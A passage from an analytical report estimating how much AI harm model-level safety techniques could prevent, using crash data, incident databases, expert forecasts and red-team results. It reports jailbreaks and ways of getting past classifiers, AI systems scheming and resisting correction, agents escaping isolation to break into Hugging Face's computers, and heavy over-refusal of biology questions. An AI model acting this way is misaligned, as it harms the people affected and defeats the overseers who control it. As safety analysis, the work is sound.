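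IIHS has since reached a similar result with its own method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and excluded incidents too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The sample is small, with 64 police-reportable crashes in all. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco.

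The 2020 IIHS study sorted past crashes by cause and estimated how many would disappear if every car were self-driving, whereas Waymo compares crash rates per mile on streets that its cars share with human drivers. Waymo's 82% therefore does not show that PAVE was right and IIHS was wrong. Nor is it a national reduction, since it covers 270 million miles, less than a hundredth of one per cent of what Americans drive in a year.

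Waymo's crash record would probably be better in a city where every car drove itself. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

Other differences favour Waymo. In 31 of the 64 crashes its car was empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Its cities get little snow. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, also told Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles.

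Both comparisons leave out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied. If every car in those areas performed as well as Waymo's on ordinary streets but brought no benefit on freeways, reach would be 78% and efficacy 68%, which gives a rough ceiling of about 53%. This calculation assumes that Waymo's crash rate would stay the same if all the other cars were self-driving too. It also includes crashes of all severities, whereas the 2020 study used only fairly serious ones.

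Still, 53% is well above a third, even counting no benefit on freeways. The most likely explanation is that Waymo's cars don't drive like people. If so, their record doesn't contradict IIHS's estimate for cars that do. But the record does show that a third was too low a ceiling for self-driving cars in general.

Where driverless cars can operate is still changing. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, the state barred its driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then suspended driverless freeway trips nationwide. An analyst calculating the ceiling in October 2026 could reasonably have counted freeways as within the technology's reach, but that was much harder to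 justify a month later.

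## What share of recorded harm can model-level techniques reach?

The estimates for child deaths and car crashes started from records of past harm, sorted by cause. AI has no equivalent of a death register or a national crash survey, but several organisations collect news reports of harm involving AI, in databases including the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository. Researchers have begun to sort the entries by cause, and the share with a cause that model-level techniques could address gives a rough estimate of the techniques' reach.

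### 1,331 incidents involving children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, examined 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of them. Two researchers classified the incidents separately and then settled their disagreements. They gave each incident one primary failure, the one most directly involved in the harm, even if several had contributed:

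- Human, organisational or contextual failures came first in 779 incidents (59%). Snap, for example, put a chatbot in its messaging app, where it discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.
- Misuse came first in 297 (22%). Students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photos of their classmates into fake nudes.
- Model behaviour came first in 196 (15%). A weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student.
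- Data handling came first in 59 (4%), nearly all of them leaks of private information.

The largest group contains three different problems. In 398 incidents, someone used AI in a way that violated the norms of the setting, such as expectations about age, supervision or consent. Another 227 involved breaches of regulations or other governance rules. In 146, the design misled children or encouraged them to trust the system too much, such as when a companion chatbot presents itself as a friend.

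Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models is necessary but can't by itself anticipate the harms most often documented for children. They did not estimate how much of the harm safety techniques could prevent, so the bounds below are new calculations from their counts. Each row adds a group of incidents to the row above and assumes that techniques prevent every incident in the included groups and no others.

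| What model-level techniques can address | Incidents | Share of 1,331 |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in model behaviour only | 196 | 15% |
| Also all misuse | 493 | 37% |
| Also data handling | 552 | 41% |
| Also misleading or over-trusted design | 698 | 52% |

Refusal training, classifiers and account suspensions all exist largely to stop misuse. The 15% is therefore too narrow, because it counts only the harm that more reliable models could prevent.

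Counting all misuse as reachable is generous, though. The app used in Almendralejo was a commercial product for making nude images, so full adoption would have required the company behind it to add a safeguard that disabled its own product. Jiao and colleagues recommend that any system able to generate images of real people verify that those people consent.

The last step, from 41% to 52%, depends on what a technique can observe. In one of the 146 design cases, a 14-year-old died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Such a relationship can become dangerous without any single message breaking a rule, so a filter that judges one message at a time could miss a danger that monitoring whole conversations might catch. Developers also control the product around the model, and can design a companion chatbot to be less like a person.

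If techniques prevented only 70% of the harm within reach, the 52% would fall to 37%.

The share within reach could also be higher than 52%. The table leaves out all 398 violations of contextual norms, including the Snap case, yet Snap could presumably have trained or filtered its chatbot to avoid those topics with 13-year-olds. Adding all 398 would raise the figure to 82%, which is surely too high, since in some of these cases the only remedy would have been not to use AI in that setting. Someone would have to reread the 398 reports to find out how many a developer could have prevented.

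### Why another study found three times as many AI failures

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reached quite different proportions. Writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, she distinguished six ways in which AI leads to harm. Three are intentional:

- *Harm by design* comes from systems built to cause harm, such as apps for making fake nudes.
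- *Misuse* includes a case in which users of the forum 4chan used a commercial voice generator to make celebrities appear to say hateful things.
- *Attacks on AI systems* are cyberattacks that change a system's behaviour or get round its safeguards.

The other three are unintentional:

- *AI failures* are errors, malfunctions and biased results. An algorithm in Arkansas miscalculated the hours of home care due to more than 19% of the disabled people in one programme.
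- *Failures of human oversight* happen when the people supervising a system don't catch its mistakes. Voice recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test for British visas as suspicious, and human reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid.
- *Integration harm* comes from a system that works as intended in an unsuitable setting. Starbucks used a scheduling algorithm that cut costs but left staff with unpredictable hours and incomes.

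Hoffmann then applied the six categories to a random sample of 200 entries from the AI Incident Database. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, or about 45%, compared with 15% in the study of children.

Different counting rules probably explain part of the gap. Hoffmann allowed several mechanisms per incident, whereas Jiao and colleagues allowed one. If a driver-assistance system misses an obstacle and the inattentive driver fails to brake, Hoffmann can count both an AI failure and a failure of oversight. Her definition of AI failure is also broad.

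The incidents also differ. Hoffmann's sample came from a database with many car crashes and at least eleven wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition. A third of the incidents involving children concerned sexualised images or sexual exploitation, where the technology often did what its user wanted. Only 47 of the 1,331 came from the database Hoffmann used.

It would be a mistake to raise the share of harm that better models could prevent from 15% to 45%, because many of Hoffmann's examples involve single-purpose systems. Refusal training for chatbots would not have fixed the Arkansas algorithm. Better testing might have helped, but the agency and its supplier found the error only after a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Hoffmann infers from such cases that either existing tests don't work well enough or companies don't use them properly. The first would be a problem of efficacy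 and the second of adoption. A ceiling assumes full adoption, so it removes only the second problem.

In another 48 of the 200 incidents (24%), Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or a developer had built one to do harm, because outsiders rarely know which model is involved. The distinction matters because a developer who wants to prevent misuse can add a filter, which a developer who intends the harm will not do. A realistic estimate of the share of incidents that model-level techniques can reach could therefore move by up to 24 percentage points, depending on how many of the 48 involved models built to do harm.

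Other counts leave misuse's share of incidents unclear. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify entries in the same database, tags about half of them as intentionally caused. Misuse was the primary failure in only 22% of the incidents involving children.

### Who could have stopped the harm?

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) classifies 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database by who was able to interrupt the harm, rather than by what caused it. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, had two language models from rival companies classify every entry independently and resolved their disagreements by rules set in advance. After he removed cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

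In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Companies chose to stop 76 of the other 241, as when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because it was producing racist posts. Government agencies stopped 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. An automatic cut-off inside the system stopped 32.

Perez also judged what could have stopped the 972 incidents. In 340, somebody had the power to stop the system and didn't use it. In 506, the technology to prevent the harm existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require its use. Stopping the remaining 126 would have required new technology.

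Perez takes this as evidence that stopping AI is mostly a legal problem. But a lack of authority is a barrier to adoption, and the ceiling is the share of harm that techniques could prevent if there were no such barriers. On this reading, existing means could have stopped 846 of the 972 incidents, or 87%, well above the 52% from the study of children.

There are good reasons not to treat 87% as a ceiling. Perez counts withdrawing a whole product as a stop, although that removes everything useful the product did. Stopping a system also does not undo the harm it has already caused. And Perez classified harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention, while acknowledging that nobody can yet screen such content reliably in advance. Giving that limitation more weight would reclassify many of the 506 cases as technical gaps.

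The legal share also varies greatly with the type of harm. When a stop was possible but missing, the missing stop was legal in 92% of economic harms but only 20% of physical ones. For agents, which are systems that act over several steps with little supervision, it was legal in 14%, although that figure is based on only 35 incidents. If agents cause a larger share of harm in future, existing techniques may therefore stop a smaller share of it.

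Perez's figure of 32 automatic cut-offs is probably too low. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), a study of reported responses to thousands of incidents, points out that lawsuits and regulators' orders make the news, while companies usually keep engineering fixes to themselves. A cut-off that works before anyone is harmed may also never be reported.

### How far can anyone trust these counts?

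The classifications are uncertain even if the reports are accurate. On a sample of 150 incidents, the two coders in the study of children had an agreement score of 0.67 on the primary failure, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call their findings on failures provisional. The four totals may be more reliable than this score suggests. The coders had most trouble separating violations of norms from breaches of governance rules, and improper use from malicious use. Each pair falls within a single group, so confusing the two categories would not change the first three bounds. The answers from Perez's two models on whether a stop was feasible matched in only 60% of cases before he resolved the differences.

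Assigning one primary cause creates a separate problem when a harm has several causes. At the school near Baltimore, nobody checked the detector's alarm before armed police responded. Either a better detector or a human check could have prevented the harm, but the incident counts only as a failure of model behaviour. There must also be incidents in the organisational group that a better model would have prevented. The bounds could therefore understate both what model-level techniques could prevent and what schools and regulators could.

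The news is a poor sample of AI harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Hoffmann suspects that they also over-represent misuse, which attracts more attention than integration harm. They largely miss harms that build up slowly without any single incident. These biases probably make model-level techniques look more effective than they are. But *Scheming in the wild* (2026) identifies a bias in the other direction, because journalists seldom cover technical incidents in which nobody dies, including many cases of AI systems scheming. The databases also omit incidents that safeguards have already prevented.

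The AI Incident Database matched poorly with more complete data on self-driving cars. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the database from January 2019 to February 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database recorded at most four incidents. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, or 0.20 after allowing for reporting delays. When the researchers used each series to sort months into phases such as "rapid expansion", the results matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

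The comparison is somewhat inexact because the database includes some crashes outside California and some involving Teslas with a human supervising. It also tests changes over time, whereas an estimate of how much harm model-level techniques can reach depends on the mix of causes. Still, the recorded mix is accurate only if journalists report each kind of harm at a similar rate, and Abraham and colleagues found erratic coverage even of one kind of harm in a closely watched industry.

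Even a complete list of incidents would not measure harm, because one entry can represent one victim or thousands. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person. The 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few of them summarised large numbers of conversations. Counting entries would give all 14 the same weight. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list as an unsolved problem the lack of agreement on whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

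New laws may not help researchers much. The European Union and California both require companies to report certain serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither requires the authorities to publish the reports.

The most serious limitation is that a ceiling concerns future harm, and the databases can't include catastrophes that haven't happened yet. Agents account for about 10% of Perez's incidents, and he found two cases of a system resisting an attempt to stop or correct it. His data end in May 2026. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a test, and 700 of them broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An analyst who used the database in May to estimate the mix of future harms would have given very little weight to such an event.

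## How much reduction do experts forecast?

Some researchers use forecasts instead of incident records to study unprecedented catastrophes. They ask experts how likely a catastrophe is, and then how likely it would be if companies and governments did more to prevent it.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 rated each risk.

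For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The top level of the scale, which MIT FutureTech has published in full, is "catastrophic". It begins at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses and also includes less tangible outcomes such as a global collapse of democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any one kind would reach.

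Experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures aimed at AI. Under pragmatic mitigation, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Pragmatic mitigation lowered the expected severity of every risk, but the chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks and didn't fall below 5% for any. The table shows the average forecasts for five of the risks, with each reduction given as a percentage of the starting value.

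| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigation | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception or weapon design, whether the cause is misuse, misalignment or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states race each other and release unsafe systems.

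The experts' average severity ratings, which fell by a median of 0.44 points on the five-point scale, are harder to interpret. Each level of financial loss is at least a hundred times as costly as the one below it, so this drop doesn't necessarily mean that expected harm fell by about a tenth. Catastrophes probably account for most of the expected harm. A 21.5% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $21.5 billion, and even a 40% chance of a $10 billion loss, the largest that counts as "severe", would add only $4 billion.

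The relative fall in the chance of catastrophe is therefore a better measure of how much harm the experts thought mitigation would prevent. It still doesn't count some benefits, such as reducing the deaths in a catastrophe from ten million to two million.

### Why these falls are not a ceiling

Cost-effective efforts would probably stop short of full adoption, so the experts' forecasts may understate what today's techniques could do. But the scenario also includes government action, and experts could assume techniques that nobody has invented yet. Both would make the forecast reductions larger than model-level techniques could achieve today. The forecasts could therefore be above or below the most that today's techniques could achieve.

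The experts also had to decide for themselves what "pragmatic" efforts would involve. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because a specific budget, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored them on a number with no clear practical meaning. They acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policy packages. For example, one expert might have pictured better classifiers and another a licensing system for AI developers.

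The forecast for competitive dynamics suggests that many experts were thinking of policy. It has the largest relative fall in the table, even though classifiers and refusal training cannot stop two companies from racing each other. Power centralisation has the smallest fall, and one expert wrote that it would be difficult to reverse "through technical interventions alone".

Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations for why the risks with the highest starting probabilities tended to fall by the most percentage points. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, mitigation may already be under way, or high probabilities may have more room to fall. The survey can't separate these explanations. But room to fall is unlikely to explain everything, since power centralisation started slightly higher than competitive dynamics but fell by 7 points, compared with 10 for competitive dynamics.

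Averages also give a lot of weight to the most worried experts. Suppose nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% in both scenarios, while a tenth puts it at 90% under business as usual and 45% with mitigation. The average falls by a third, from 13.5% to 9%, even though nine of the ten expect mitigation to make no difference. The real panel disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, so a few people may have had a large effect on the results.

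Readers cannot add up the forecast reductions across the 24 risks, because the categories overlap and Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for the probability that at least one catastrophe would occur.

### How much depends on the pace of AI progress?

The Delphi probabilities look high compared with those from another survey. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks for predictions from AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%.

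A 62% risk by 2050 would be about 18% in any five years if the yearly risk were constant. The Delphi panel estimated a higher risk, 21.5%, for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold for deaths was a million rather than 50. Its estimate may be higher partly because it also counted less tangible harms.

Saeri and colleagues accept that their experts may be worse at judging probabilities than trained forecasters, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The relative falls could still be about right, because they would stay the same if every expert doubled both probabilities.

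The 2026 survey covered different rates of AI progress, but not different levels of safety effort. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at intellectual and physical work. The median expert gave a 1% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%.

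The risk is therefore 80% lower in the slow scenario, a larger relative difference than any in the Delphi table. But slower progress doesn't count towards the ceiling, which assumes that AI systems stay about as useful as they are. The forecasts also don't show what a deliberate slowdown would achieve, because progress might be slow due to technical problems, and that world could differ in many ways from one where governments agreed to slow AI down.

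The pace of AI progress may still affect how much harm current safety techniques could prevent. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters thought rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt, and safeguards that work on today's systems might not work on much more capable ones.

Some forecasters also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Their probabilities therefore include some future mitigation, which would lower a ceiling calculated from them.

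The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Techniques that halved the AI risk would therefore reduce the total risk by about a third in the rapid scenario and 15% in the slow one.

### Safeguards against an AI-assisted epidemic

Another Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), specified which safeguards it covered. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

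The median expert put this at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.25% when experts assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that leading models were closed, developers had safeguards against jailbreaks, and major economies required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

The AI ability adds 0.95 percentage points of risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points. That is about 89% of the added risk but only 68% of the total risk.

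This forecast is closer than the Delphi forecast to an upper limit on how much harm current techniques could prevent, because the measures are specific and the law would require some of them. But the experts had to guess how well the jailbreak safeguards would work, and an expert who assumed nobody could get round them would have forecast a larger reduction than one who expected frequent failures.

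The 0.4% forecast also combines measures on AI models with screening by DNA companies, and it doesn't separate their effects. The upper limit on what the model measures could achieve therefore depends on how much screening contributes. If screening alone removed half of the added risk, the model measures would have to remove 79% of the remainder to reach the combined 89% reduction. If screening removed 80%, they would have to remove only 47% of the remainder.

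The 89% is harder to interpret because DNA screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. If screening halved the original risk from 0.3% to 0.15%, for example, the remaining risk from AI would be 0.25 percentage points rather than 0.1, and the safeguards would have removed 74% of the added risk instead of 89%.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* explains that screening of DNA synthesis orders in the United States was largely voluntary for decades, although political support for stronger rules is growing. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that about 80% of commercial providers would have to screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. It argues that screening can work without reaching every provider, as long as attackers don't know which ones screen. Chatbots are different because an attacker can often find out whether one will help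 by asking it.

Requiring models to be closed would not affect copies that people had already downloaded, and it would take a useful kind of model away from legitimate users.

The sample is another weakness. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a critique of several such surveys, points out that the institute invited about 1,500 experts and only 46 took part, a response rate of 3%. The institute had told invitees to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. People willing to spend that long on the subject may be more worried about it than their colleagues.

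*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimated a similar increase in risk, using a mathematical model that covers only attacks by individuals and very small groups. Righetti put the yearly chance that such an attack causes an epidemic at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI could teach laboratory skills and help plan the attack and nobody added further safeguards. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave a median estimate of 0.1%, rising to 0.6% under the same conditions.

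On Righetti's figures, AI would account for about 85% of the risk in that scenario, compared with 76% in the institute's. This agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the institute helped run the survey of reviewers and the two projects therefore weren't fully independent. Righetti's range for the higher estimate is also wide, from 0.15% to 13%.

### How accurate were the forecasters?

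Some of the forecasts about AI's abilities can already be checked, though it will take years to find out whether the forecasts of epidemics were accurate. One concerned the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop the test.

Most people in the institute's study expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on this test until after 2030. TIME reports that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. By April 2025, two months after it closed, researchers had found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so, so most of the forecasts were more than five years too late.

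The same experts had forecast that the yearly risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI reached this level. A later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely a similar outbreak was in 2028. AI had already passed the test when they were asked, but their median forecast was still 0.3%.

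The two surveys aren't perfectly comparable, because they had different respondents and the later question also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. Still, the experts in the first survey probably overestimated how much a good score on a written test would affect the risk.

The later survey also asked for predictions about an experiment already under way. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three most important tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Active Site randomly assigned the novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several language models from mid-2025. It had removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of the models.

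The table compares the median forecasts of how many people would complete all three tasks with the results.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, whole group | 12% | 27% |
| Forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the models made no significant difference. With 153 participants, the results correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other. These numbers are too small to rule out a real benefit, but they are hard to reconcile with a success rate of 27%.

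Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least. That is true of their forecasts of success rates, but a ceiling on the reduction depends on how much AI adds to those rates, and the two groups were much closer on that. The superforecasters' medians imply an increase of 8 percentage points, which would double the rate, and the virologists' imply 10 points, which would raise it by a third. Both groups expected a benefit that didn't appear in the trial.

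Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. One reason may be that a novice has to carry out the advice by hand, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

Of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak after learning the results, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents expected 7% of novices with language models to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. These predictions may well be too low, because an earlier group badly underestimated AI's progress on the virology test.

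The 68% reduction in the institute's earlier study assumes a world where AI has enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, which is far from what Active Site observed in its trial with mid-2025 models. Parry and colleagues also asked about a less extreme case, in which a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and only 5% without. The median forecast probability of a large outbreak then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Safeguards that removed 89% of that added risk would reduce the total by about half. If language models gave novices no help, even perfect safeguards on the models would prevent none of the outbreaks that novices cause.

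## How well do current techniques stop deliberate misuse?

The experts who forecast AI-assisted epidemics had to guess how well safeguards against jailbreaks would work. Developers and government testers measure this by having skilled people attack the safeguards. On the best-protected services, an expert can now need many hours to get detailed help with a weapon. But this protection is strongest for a few subjects on a few companies' models, and most of it disappears once someone can download a model and run it privately.

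### Where each technique stops working

The table shows what four techniques do to stop the novice who wants help with a biological weapon, and how much of each still works if the novice downloads an open-weight model instead of using a company's service.

| Technique | What it does | Where it stops | After download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model | The user can supply the missing material | Remains, but further training can add the knowledge |
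| Refusal training | Makes the model decline harmful requests | A jailbreak can get past it | Basic techniques can remove it cheaply |
| Classifiers | Block harmful requests and answers | Each covers only certain subjects | The user can switch them off |
| Account monitoring | Finds and suspends suspicious users | The user can open another account or leave | The developer has no account to monitor |

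Account monitoring is the hardest of the four to measure, because a developer doesn't know how many malicious users it has missed. Classifiers are easier to test, and Anthropic has published the most detailed results.

### How well do the strongest classifiers work?

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's original system. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules about what the model may help with, uses it to generate many artificial training examples, and trains two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

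That system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23% to computing costs. Attackers also learned to disguise requests and answers so that neither looked harmful alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. To reduce the cost, a much cheaper linear probe first checks the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while writing, for signs of harmful content. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

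They tested four designs by paying people to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious jailbreak if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Red-team requests | Serious jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
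|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last design had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, but attackers found only one, which is too few to establish how much better the design is. At the oldest design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average in 198,000 requests, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates the improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The reduction in computation is much clearer, and it may matter more for adoption, since a company has less reason to leave out a safeguard that needs almost no extra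 computation.

In about 1,700 hours, nobody in the test got all eight answers from the last design at the required level of detail. But paid volunteers may not be the best attackers. Experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and substantial effort to get eight fully detailed answers from the third design, which nobody in the programme had done.

A jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks of a kind the older classifiers had trouble blocking cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. The difference between 32% and 49% worried the researchers, who think attackers can probably find jailbreaks that weaken the model less.

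### What did government testers find?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. A universal jailbreak is an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. The answers testers obtained with these attacks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

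The effort needed to break safeguards has risen sharply in some cases. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, that both had safeguards against biological misuse. An expert broke the safeguards on one in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking those on the other took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar jailbreak.

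Other systems released around the same time were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. Even on a well-protected system, the testers usually found it easier to get harmful answers on subjects other than biology, and the system answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

The institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The effort that companies put into their defences seemed to matter much more.

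Part of this unevenness exists because some companies protect their models less well than others. An estimate of the ceiling assumes that every company matches the most careful one, in which case the systems that took ten minutes to break would take seven hours. Differences between subjects would be harder to remove. The institute suggests that misuse is easier to block without harming useful work when few legitimate requests resemble it, but a fraudulent email can look much like an ordinary one.

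### Newer tests on hacking

By mid-2026, developers were also applying strong classifiers to cyberattacks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with a separate set of safeguards against hacking. SC Media reports that an automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of its attempts against the model, compared with 56.6% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker could make 400 moves and go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones. A public bounty programme then drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced two jailbreaks that worked on single tasks but no universal one.

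Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, includes test results from outside firms. Gray Swan, an AI security testing firm, used an automated attacker to try to get answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 that could help either attackers or defenders. The attacker got useful answers to two questions, both of which could help either side.

GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, while its predecessor refused 59%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). These figures probably overstate the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote its fixed set of jailbreak prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. But the system card's jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers that OpenAI runs alongside the model, which an attacker using the real service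 would also have to get past.

Developers ran or commissioned all of these 2026 tests on their own products. They benefit from good results, but also from finding weaknesses before criminals do.

### What do safeguards cost legitimate users?

A classifier that refuses 0.05% of all traffic, or one request in 2,000, can refuse a much larger share of biology requests, because most people never ask a chatbot about pathogens. If 1% of requests concerned biology and all the refusals fell on those, the classifier would refuse 5% of biology requests.

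Fable 5's safeguards were much more disruptive for users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it launched the model. A weaker model answered the blocked questions instead. SecurityWeek reported that at least 95% of early sessions involved no such switch. Both reports can be true because biologists are a small share of users.

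In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which reduced these switches by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or test results now mostly reach the stronger model. Anthropic continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design, and conceded that this made the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It kept these blocks because medical work can closely resemble weapons work. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

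The ceiling on preventable harm assumes that AI systems stay about as useful as they are now, so it can't use an efficacy figure from a classifier that blocks almost all biology. Giving verified researchers separate access, as Anthropic has begun to do, would block less legitimate research without loosening the classifier for everyone else.

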